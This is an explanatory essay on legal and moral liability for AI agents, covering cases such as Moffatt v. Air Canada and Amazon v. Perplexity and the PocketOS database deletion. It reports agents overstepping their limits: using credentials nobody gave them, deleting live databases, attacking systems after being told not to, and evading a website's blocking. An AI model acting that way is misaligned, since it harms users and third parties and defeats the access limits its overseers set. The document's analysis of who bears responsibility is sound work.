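Legislators dealt with automated contracts long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which 49 US states have adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) has a similar rule, which applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

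A user therefore can't avoid liability for a purchase just because software placed the order. The statutes don't fully settle whether a purchase outside the user's instructions is attributable to the user. If a shopping agent retries after a timeout and buys a second item, the shop has received two valid orders from the user's account, so the user probably has to rely on the shop's returns policy. The uniform act lets individuals undo some mistakes made while dealing with another party's automated system, but it doesn't clearly cover a mistake by the individual's own agent.

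In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs trade with each other. A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange had led to trades at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled them, arguing that the trading firm on the other side must have known the price was a mistake. Nobody at the firm had been watching, so the majority looked at what its programmer had known and intended, and held that the contracts stood. That approach suited a program that did exactly what its programmer had written, but it would be much harder to apply to a language model, because nobody writes its individual decisions in advance.

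### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. But a page the chatbot linked to stated that the airline didn't give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

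In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It said that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was less reliable than another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

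The tribunal's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, so it had no access it could misuse. The ruling was also based on negligence, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence. The case therefore doesn't establish that a deployer is liable for every mistake its agent makes.

### A user's permission and a website's refusal

Moffatt's case was between a company and its customer. A shopping agent adds a third party, the owner of the website it visits, who may refuse what the user has allowed. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the first major case about such a conflict.

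Perplexity, an AI startup, makes a web browser called Comet that runs on the user's computer. Comet's optional Assistant can shop in the user's Amazon account. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before and after the launch that it did not permit this. Perplexity chose not to give the Assistant its own "user-agent string", the label a browser sends to a website. A separate label would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. In its complaint, quoted by Educated Guesswork, Amazon alleges that Perplexity labelled the Assistant's visits as coming from Google Chrome.

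According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity holds that an agent inherits its user's permissions. This is the inheritance rule, *E* = *U*. But the user's permissions, *U*, include only what Amazon allows, and Amazon says its terms require agents to identify themselves. Amazon also had a commercial reason to object. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* reports that shopping agents bypass advertisements, which earned Amazon roughly $68.6 billion in 2025.

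Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. For its CFAA claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond what it was authorized to access, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

On March 9, 2026, the district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Law360's *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com* (2026) reports that the order would have kept Perplexity's agents out of protected areas of Amazon's store. The judge accepted that the customers had given the Assistant permission but found that Amazon probably had not authorized it.

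The judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in that case that a platform can shut out a third party even if users have shared their passwords with it. If the third party continues after a cease-and-desist letter, its access is unauthorized. Kieran McCarthy, a guest writer on a law blog, objected in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* that the district court had ignored what was new about the case before it, which is that the agent acts as the user's delegate.

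The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and vacated it on August 4.

### Who "accessed" Amazon?

The district court had focused on whether Amazon authorized the access, but the appeals court decided the case on a separate element of the law, whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. The three judges concluded that it probably hadn't, so they didn't need to decide whether the customers' permission was enough.

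Their reasoning depended heavily on how the software works, which Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) describes:

1. The user asks the Assistant to do something on Amazon, such as find a product.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers analyse the screenshots and send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The user's browser carries out the instructions. It alone communicates with Amazon.

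The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Following a Supreme Court decision, they treated access as entry into a computer system. By that definition, the user entered Amazon's system with the Assistant's help. Perplexity had only received screenshots and sent instructions.

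The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because it had mostly been about authorization. They also compared the Assistant with an earlier case's browser extension, which passively collected data Meta had already sent to its users. The Assistant did more than that, but Perplexity's servers still had no direct contact with Amazon's.

The judges also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguities in criminal statutes against liability. If Perplexity had broken the law, its customers might have committed a crime by helping it, and the judges doubted that Congress had wanted that. They found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak and thought an injunction would limit consumer choice.

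Software isn't a person, but that doesn't settle which person was using it, and a tool can have two users at once. Perplexity sent the navigation instructions from its own servers, so it was more involved than a manufacturer that has already sold its product. The California statute also covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed. SCC Online reports that the judges acknowledged the statute may define access more broadly, but still treated the user as the person responsible. Their treatment of the user as responsible despite that broader definition seems the weakest part of the opinion.

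Eric Goldman, who runs the blog, writes in comments on McCarthy's post that he expects courts to examine what agent providers do for their users. He says a provider that crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line" may become the one who legally acts. In 2007 Ticketmaster won a case against RMG, a company whose software helped brokers buy up tickets. Goldman asks whether, under the August reasoning, Ticketmaster would have had to sue the brokers instead.

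The judges kept the holding narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They limited it to access under the anti-hacking laws, based on the evidence about this one product, and did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. The outcome could be different for an agent that contacts websites from its developer's servers, though the website might notice no difference. Miller (2026) suggests in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules* that the ruling gives developers a strong incentive to run agents through users' own browsers and devices.

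### What has happened since August

Amazon asked for a rehearing, warning that the decision exposed website owners to the "rogue actions and unintended consequences" of agents, according to MLex (2026). The court refused on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). If Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon directly, the August ruling would lose its main factual basis.

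At a hearing on November 20, the district judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026). An employee who uses the Assistant on Amazon is a person, so the distinction between tools and people would presumably not protect the company from that claim. By December 1, the judge had dismissed some of the amended claims but let those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, according to Eslinger's later report, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. The case is still open, and neither side has won at trial.

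Amazon has blocked Muse too. On September 20, shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon began to see a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use a password from secure storage without seeing it.

These complaints are all about Meta, but Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out that the agreement Amazon cites is with the shopper. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* makes the same point about Perplexity. The terms on agents apply to Amazon users who "use, allow, enable, or cause" an agent's deployment. A ruling that protects the developer may therefore leave its customers easier to sue than the developer, though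 a retailer has obvious reasons not to sue its own shoppers.

### Open access and the anti-hacking law

When an agent uses its access for the wrong purpose, there is often no violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police officer who used his own valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Supreme Court held that people don't exceed their authorized access by obtaining information they are allowed to obtain, even if their purpose is improper. By the same reasoning, there is probably no violation if an assistant is allowed to open a shared mailbox for one task and searches it for another.

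Contract law can apply even when the CFAA doesn't. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that copying public web pages isn't unauthorized access under the CFAA. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction, as Ropes & Gray note. Website owners can also try claims such as unfair competition or trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, here a server).

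The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) may not apply even when an agent breaks through a real barrier. In Anthropic's security exercises, the testers believed the network was closed, so it is hard to say that any person intentionally accessed the systems of the real company that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked. If the model is only a tool, perhaps nobody broke that law. The attacked company could instead sue for negligence, but it would have to show that someone should have checked the connection or watched the run.

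### California's ban on the "autonomous AI" defence

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant in such a negligence case from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies when a plaintiff sues someone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm.

An agent can sometimes use access that nobody has authorized it to use. If an office agent finds an administrator's password and uses it to delete a customer's files, neither the deployer nor the developer can avoid liability by pointing out that the agent chose to use the password.

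Even under AB 316, the customer has to prove a breach of duty or some other ground for liability. Defendants can also present evidence that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. For example, the deployer could argue that the developer supplied a reckless model, and the developer could argue that the deployer left the password where the agent could get it.

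The foreseeability argument could bring back part of the defense that the law excludes. "The agent acted on its own" and "no reasonable company would have expected the agent to do that" may describe the same event. The second argument is fairer, because a court can compare it with what the company knew. Deployers could have made it more easily in 2024 than they can now, because several developers have since published accounts of agents using credentials nobody gave them.

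### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act works mainly through duties that regulators enforce. Most of these duties fall on the "provider", which develops an AI system or has one developed and markets it under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. A person who uses an agent privately, for example to sell an old keyboard, is neither a provider nor a deployer.

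The Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must manage risks, build in logging and human oversight, and protect the system against attack. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. A deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can become subject to the provider's duties.

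These duties do not yet apply in December 2026. They were due to start in August, but amendments that the European Parliament and the Council agreed in 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for most stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. An ordinary email assistant would usually not be high-risk even then.

In the EU, providers of general-purpose models have had documentation duties since August 2025. Those whose models pose "systemic risk", a category that covers the most powerful models, must also assess and reduce those risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine general-purpose model providers since August 2026. Since that month, providers of AI systems that talk to people have also had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. An automatic message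 such as "Yep I'm here!" to a keyboard buyer could raise a question under that rule.

The EU AI Act doesn't determine whose permission an agent needs to use a mailbox or a website. A deployer that gives a high-risk agent far more access than the provider's instructions allow will breach the Act once the duties apply, whether or not the agent misuses that access. But the Act gives an injured person no general right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. National negligence and contract law therefore still decide most claims, although a breach of the Act may help to show carelessness.

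### The revised Product Liability Directive

Product liability lets some injured people get compensation without proving that anyone was careless, but they must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused their harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The 1985 directive still governs older products, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software.

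A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, how the product interacts with other products and any ability to learn after its release. It is foreseeable that people will approve permission prompts without reading them carefully. A court could therefore find an agent defective because one careless click on "always allow" let it delete everything, though the manufacturer may blame the user. The court could also reduce the compensation if the user was at fault.

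The revised directive also helps claimants with evidence. A court can order a company to disclose relevant records and can presume a defect if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes a defect, or its causal link to the harm, excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it if the claimant shows that it is likely. That could help someone who can't re-run the model. The manufacturer's liability to the victim also stays the same if an outsider, such as a hacker exploiting a flaw, contributed to the harm.

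The directive's main limit is the kind of harm it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. If an agent deletes someone's family photographs, that person may have a claim. The directive would not have covered the deletion of PocketOS's company database. It also excludes purely financial losses and privacy breaches on their own, so neither the summary leaked to a competitor nor Robb's exposed address would qualify. Financial losses and privacy breaches are among the most likely results of misused access, and claims for them still fall under contract, negligence and data-protection law.

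### Contracts that move the cost

Businesses can agree in advance who will pay for an agent's mistakes, and these agreements may matter more to them than any of these statutes. Suppose the email assistant sends a partner firm's trade secrets to a competitor, and the firm loses $400,000. The firm's confidentiality agreement with the manager's employer may entitle it to recover that sum without proving that anyone was careless. The employer's contract with the company that supplied the agent caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, or $30,000. The employer must pay the other $370,000, even if re-runs show that a more cautious model would almost never have sent the file.

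An indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, can shift the cost from the supplier to the employer. If the employer has agreed to indemnify the supplier for claims arising from its use of the agent, and the partner firm successfully sues the supplier, the supplier can require the employer to cover the loss. Terms that make a customer responsible for everything an agent does under the customer's account have a similar effect.

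Liability caps and indemnities normally bind only the parties that agreed to them. The partner firm never accepted the cap, so it can still claim its full loss from anyone who owes it a duty. Courts may also refuse to enforce unfair terms against consumers. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can't contract out of its liability to an injured person. Between businesses, courts usually enforce caps and indemnities, at least for ordinary negligence, though an indemnity is worth little if the company that gave it can't pay.

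## How should responsibility be divided among developer, deployer, tool provider and user?

Contracts and courts can determine who pays for an accident, but that party is not necessarily the one that should pay. The deletion of a company's database in April 2026 is a good case for testing how to divide responsibility fairly, because four organisations each supplied something without which it would not have happened.

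### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings. On Friday, April 24, a coding agent was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The hosting company Railway stored the data.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane says the agent ran into a credential mismatch, searched for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete stored data. With a single request to Railway, the agent used the token to delete a volume (a unit of storage) that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the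 backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars.

Railway confirms the central facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for the company that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that Railway's system carried out the request immediately. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours, during which customers could undo them, but the agent used an older route without this delay.

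Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root". Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to a workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the limits Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows. A token confined to the live environment, where the domains presumably were, might still have been able to delete the live database.

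Railway recovered the data that Sunday. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane had connected (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane had first alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, so much of the weekend's disruption came from the delay before a recovery that was possible all along.

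The agent's "confession" is weaker evidence. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, which would mean it was mistaken about what it was deleting. Crane's statement that it wanted to "fix" the mismatch uses the agent's own word, and Railway's post repeats the idea without adding support. The rule the agent confessed to breaking was about destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking code, so it didn't literally cover the deletion. The token, the command and the missing delay are facts whatever the agent's motive was.

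### Four parties and their precautions

| Party | What it controlled | What it knew or could have known | A cheap precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, deployer and user | Where it kept keys, and whether it had a backup elsewhere | It had stored a Railway key, though Crane says it didn't know the key's power | Keep the key off the agent's machine |
| Cursor, maker of the host | Which commands its software could stop or hold for approval | Its agents had ignored instructions before | Require approval for deletions outside the project |
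| Anthropic, model developer | The model's training and the warnings published with it | The model sometimes used other people's tokens | Warn customers prominently |
| Railway, hosting company and tool provider | What each token could do, and how deletion worked | Its dashboard delayed deletions and this route didn't | Apply the same delay everywhere |

The entry for Cursor is the least certain. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands from destroying live systems. He also says a Cursor employee acknowledged a "critical bug" in December 2025, after an agent carried on despite the instruction "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". But his post doesn't say whether PocketOS required approval for each command. If PocketOS had switched approvals off, it bears part of the responsibility assigned to Cursor. Cursor's own account is also missing. When Railway published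 its statement, Tom's Hardware had seen none from Cursor or Anthropic, according to its article *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

### Control and the responsibility gap

Traditionally, people are held responsible for what they control. The philosopher Andreas Matthias applies this principle to machines in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that an operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator because it describes what the machine will do. For example, you are responsible if you use a candle properly and burn your house down, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

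Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement. In one example, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic makes an executive wait half an hour on the 34th floor and miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The programmer can't simply remove such errors either, since the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where someone suffers a loss but nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

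The argument fits the moment of the deletion fairly well. Nobody at PocketOS chose it, and nobody at Anthropic could have predicted that particular command. A released language model usually doesn't keep changing its internal settings as Matthias's lift does, but its behaviour varies with everything it reads, so it is still hard to predict.

The argument applies poorly to the preceding months, when people decided where to keep the key, how much power to give it and whether deletions should take effect at once. They could have decided differently without predicting what any agent would do. Matthias makes a similar allowance in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. That exception covers much of the PocketOS case.

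Other philosophers object that there is more than one responsibility gap. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026) notes that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish a gap in blame from gaps in explaining oneself to the people affected, explaining oneself to the public, and taking care beforehand. A company can close one gap without closing the others. Railway, for example, gave a public explanation within days, whether or not anyone there deserved blame. If Cursor and Anthropic said nothing, they would leave a gap in explanation unrelated to how unpredictable the model was.

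Matthias also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together for most of the paper. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) examines problems of both kinds for robots whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. Separating the two makes the gap less alarming, because the law already makes some people, such as employers, pay for harm they didn't control, so victims can still get compensation even if nobody deserves blame.

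### Who could have seen it coming?

Anthropic's share of the responsibility is larger if it is judged by what the company could foresee than by what it could control. In February 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Opus 4.6, a report on its tests of the model. During internal use, someone had asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched for a token, found one that it was aware belonged to someone else, and used it. Another time it took a Slack token from the machine it was running on and posted a message from its user's account. So Anthropic knew two months before the PocketOS deletion that this model sometimes took credentials without permission.

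The deletion itself was harder to foresee. In Anthropic's coding tests, which covered deleting data volumes, Opus 4.6 was more careful than its predecessor about destructive actions. But when given impossible tasks on a graphical interface, it often used workarounds nobody had approved, even when its instructions discouraged them. That was a reason to doubt that PocketOS's written safety rules would be enough.

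If a developer's published warnings increase its liability, developers will publish fewer of them or stop looking for problems. It would be fairer to judge a developer by what a careful one would have tested for and found, whether or not it did so itself. Publishing a warning also shouldn't shift all responsibility to customers, because a small rental-software company is unlikely to read a long technical report before updating its coding tool.

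Deployers can also find warning signs if they check how their agents are set up. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off approval for each command while credentials for live databases were within their agents' reach. Two of the agents deleted tables from live systems. The developers had authorized both deletions and the tables were temporary, so the company had no reason to treat the deletions as security incidents. But the same setup would have let an agent delete something important, and anyone who checked the settings could have seen that risk.

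Surprise is also a weaker excuse for a deployer who gives an agent such access today than it was for Crane in April, because deployers have now had more warning. Antipov (July 2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database. Backups saved only part of the data.

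### Blaming the nearest person

Much of the early criticism went to Crane. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, some social media users said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, and he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." Cooper told ABC News that the customer's AI had been "granted" a token with full permissions, although his company's post says the agent found it. Nobody had authorized the agent to use the token.

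This kind of criticism risks creating what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, and this protects the technology and the companies behind it.

*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) finds a similar structure around coding agents. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating whether to use any suggestion. This is reasonable when the software proposes a line of code and waits for approval. But when an agent runs a command without asking, the user can evaluate it only after it has run.

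Blaming Crane for not stopping a nine-second deletion would therefore put him in the crumple zone. PocketOS can fairly be blamed for leaving a powerful key on the machine, though, because it had real control over that. In PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, Crane calls keeping the key there "our mistake", but compares PocketOS to someone who pays for airbags that turn out not to exist. The comparison fits the safeguards that Cursor and Railway advertised, but it has limits, because a driver with missing airbags may still have caused the crash.

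### Benefit and the cost of prevention

Another principle is that those who profit from a risky activity should bear its losses. All four companies benefited, PocketOS from faster programming and the other three from payment. The principle gives a good reason not to leave the loss with the rental firms, which had no say in the use of the agent and gained little from it. It is much less useful for ranking the four companies' responsibility, because a company's revenue from a customer is weak evidence of how it could have prevented the harm.

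The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply should bear its cost, which gives them a reason to prevent it. Suppose a hosting company has 10,000 customers, and each would need an hour of work worth $50 to find its stray keys. The searches would cost $500,000 in total, and some customers would still miss a key. If the company can delay every deletion at a cost of $50,000, it should do so.

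Railway had already judged delayed deletion worthwhile for its dashboard, even though it takes extra storage and annoys customers who want their data gone. Within days of the accident, it extended the delay to the older route. These decisions make a stronger case against Railway than hindsight alone could, because almost any precaution looks worthwhile once we know it was needed.

The cheapest precaution depends on the harm, however. A 48-hour delay would not stop an agent from using the same token to copy customer records instead of deleting them. Preventing that requires a narrower token or a key kept somewhere else. Retraining a model is expensive and may not work, but it could protect customers of every host, so the cost per accident avoided might be low. Assigning responsibility by cost of prevention can therefore give several parties separate duties.

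### One payer or several?

Strict liability for the deployer would make PocketOS compensate its customers without anyone having to prove it was careless. This is simple for the rental firms, which have a contract with PocketOS and may never have heard of Railway or Cursor. PocketOS also chose to use the agent, and it can insure against the risk and include the cost in its prices.

But strict liability would not compensate PocketOS for its own losses. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) separates the company's lost data and revenue from what it might owe customers, which depends on its contracts with them. PocketOS was the main victim as well as the deployer. If PocketOS cannot recover any of these costs, Railway has less reason to fix its deletion system.

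Who bears liability for agents affects how people use them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025), a report on a closed workshop in Washington, platforms that are liable will restrict what agents can do and require them to be identified, while customers who are liable will be slower to adopt them. Participants wanted builders, integrators, platforms and users to share responsibility, and favoured deciding in advance who is accountable for each stage, for example through strict liability.

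Sharing responsibility raises the "problem of many hands," the difficulty of holding anyone to account for an outcome when many people contributed to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says this gets harder as the system gets more complex. If a different choice by any one of the four companies would have saved the database, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each a degree of responsibility of 1, so it can't rank them.

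Having contributed to an accident is not enough, as *It Is Not My Code Anymore* argues. To hold someone responsible, one needs a relevant contribution, a duty that applied to it, and evidence connecting the two. By that standard the four companies are not equal:

- **Railway** seems to deserve the largest share. It controlled the token's reach and the instant deletion, and it already used a safer method elsewhere.
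- **PocketOS** comes next, for the key and for having no recent backup with another provider.
- **Cursor's** share could be large or small, depending on whether PocketOS had turned approvals off and whether the advertised guardrails should have caught the command.
- **Anthropic** probably has the smallest share of this accident, since the others could have prevented it with any model. It still has a duty to correct a tendency it had found in its own tests.

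Putting percentages on these shares would be guesswork. A workable compromise is to let the rental firms claim from PocketOS, and let PocketOS recover part of the money from suppliers that breached a duty. The rental firms would then have only one company to pursue, and the suppliers would still have some reason to meet their duties. The compromise fails if PocketOS goes bankrupt before it pays, or if its suppliers' contracts cap what it can recover.

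### What principal-agent theory adds

Economists have long studied what goes wrong when one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal). In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt applies this work and the law of agency to AI. Kolt identifies problems of information, discretion and loyalty: an agent may know things its principal doesn't, it has to make choices its instructions don't settle, and it may not serve the principal faithfully.

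The PocketOS case clearly involved problems of information and discretion. The agent's record showed which token it was about to use, but Crane didn't know. The task also left the agent free to choose how to fix the credential mismatch. Whether there was a loyalty problem is less clear. There is no sign that the agent was serving anyone else, although Cursor and Anthropic had also shaped its behavior.

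Principals manage human agents by offering incentives, monitoring their work and punishing disloyalty. Kolt doubts that these methods will work well on systems that act very fast, at great scale and for reasons people can't interpret. A bonus would not have motivated the PocketOS agent, and a supervisor would have had only nine seconds to intervene. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activity visible and to assign liability for it.

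The theory assumes an agent with interests of its own, which a language model may not have. That matters for incentives and perhaps for loyalty. Most of the analysis still applies, though, because a principal can be badly informed about an agent without interests and can leave it too much discretion.

### Should agents have duties of their own?

If incentives for people aren't enough, the law could try to act on the agents directly. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested liability for a class of "electronic persons". Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a more detailed proposal in *How to Count AIs*, starting with the problem of working out which AI did what.

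In their opening story, a user lets an AI improve a home internet connection. The AI creates 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' models, and some of these agents bring in more agents. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. One or more agents had entered default passwords on networks they could reach. Nobody can tell which agent approved this, or for whom it was working.

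Arbel and colleagues want two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human principal, much as banks must identify their customers. "Thick" identity identifies the AI agents themselves as lasting units with stable goals, so that the law can reward and punish them. They think thin identity is not enough because the people behind an agent may be abroad, unable to pay, or have taken every reasonable care. They point out that if an employee commits murder at work, we don't hold only the employer liable.

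Their solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. It would work roughly like this:

1. Identifiable people own the A-corp. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.
2. The owners give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager.
3. The manager gives other AIs limited permissions to act for the A-corp.
4. An action without the certificate doesn't legally count as the A-corp's.
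5. If the A-corp causes harm, it pays damages from its own property.

They expect the managers to be careful about whom they trust, because a subordinate with different goals could waste the money and computing power the A-corp needs. They expect A-corps that choose badly to run out of resources and disappear. They state in their contents page that voluntary adoption will not be enough, and they would use access to US markets and computing power to enforce the rules.

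### No assets, no deterrence and a shield for owners

An agent that is sued can't pay damages unless it owns property. An A-corp can own property, but it may not own enough. Suppose an A-corp owns $50,000 and is considering a shortcut that saves it $1,000 but has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $10,000, so it shouldn't take the shortcut. But it can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $500, and the shortcut is profitable. Lawmakers could require insurance for the full $1 million. An insurer that noticed the shortcut would charge about $10,000 to cover it, which is more than the shortcut saves, but insurers would first need reliable data on how often agents cause damage.

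Critics can also doubt that punishment deters software. Arbel and colleagues reply that an AI needn't be conscious or fear anything to be deterred, because almost any long-term goal requires resources, and losing them gets in the way. This argument is reasonable for agents that have stable goals and plan ahead, but much less convincing for current agents. In some re-runs, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a target after being told not to, so a possible fine months later seems unlikely to have more effect. The reply that badly run A-corps will die out doesn't depend on any one agent responding to punishment, but each failure may leave victims.

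The most serious objection seems to be that an A-corp would shield its owners. Companies could put their riskiest agents into thinly funded A-corps and let those A-corps fail. Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime. Arbel and colleagues answer that the certificate makes each A-corp's owners traceable, and that owners could still be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. But this brings back much of the original dispute, because a victim would again have to show what each person controlled and could have foreseen. To avoid creating a shield, the law would have to hold the A-corp liable in addition to its owners and suppliers, rather than in their place.

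Registration can be useful without any of this. A register that links agents to their owners would provide thin identity without giving the agents duties or property. It would help most in cases like the home network, where nobody knows whose agent acted. It would have helped less at PocketOS, where everybody knew within minutes whose agent it was. A certificate with narrow permissions could have prevented the deletion there if Railway had checked for it, but so could an ordinary token that worked only for domains.

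## Which rules and records show who allowed what?

A register can show who owns an agent, but not what the owner allowed it to do. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government intelligence and cyber security agency, the user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant couldn't reverse it. The gym couldn't tell from the user's name alone what the user had asked for, or why its own system let one customer's assistant remove another customer.

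### One email, recorded badly and well

An investigator has to find out which agent acted, for whom, under which grant of permission, for what stated purpose, and who approved it. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions want records that let companies reconstruct events and distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did.

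Suppose the manager's assistant sends the summary of Tuesday's meeting to Bob instead of Alice. Here is what two different logs might hold:

| Question | Poor record | Good record |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Message sent to Bob at 14:02 | Message sent to Bob at 14:02 |
| Which agent acted? | `mail-bot` | Email assistant no. 17, with its model version |
| For whom? | Nothing | The manager, by name |
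| Under which grant? | Nothing | Grant 208: send one message to Alice |
| For what purpose? | Nothing | To share Tuesday's summary with the partner firm |
| Who approved it? | Nothing | The manager, at 14:01, on a screen showing Alice's address |
| When does the grant expire? | Never | 15:00 the same day |

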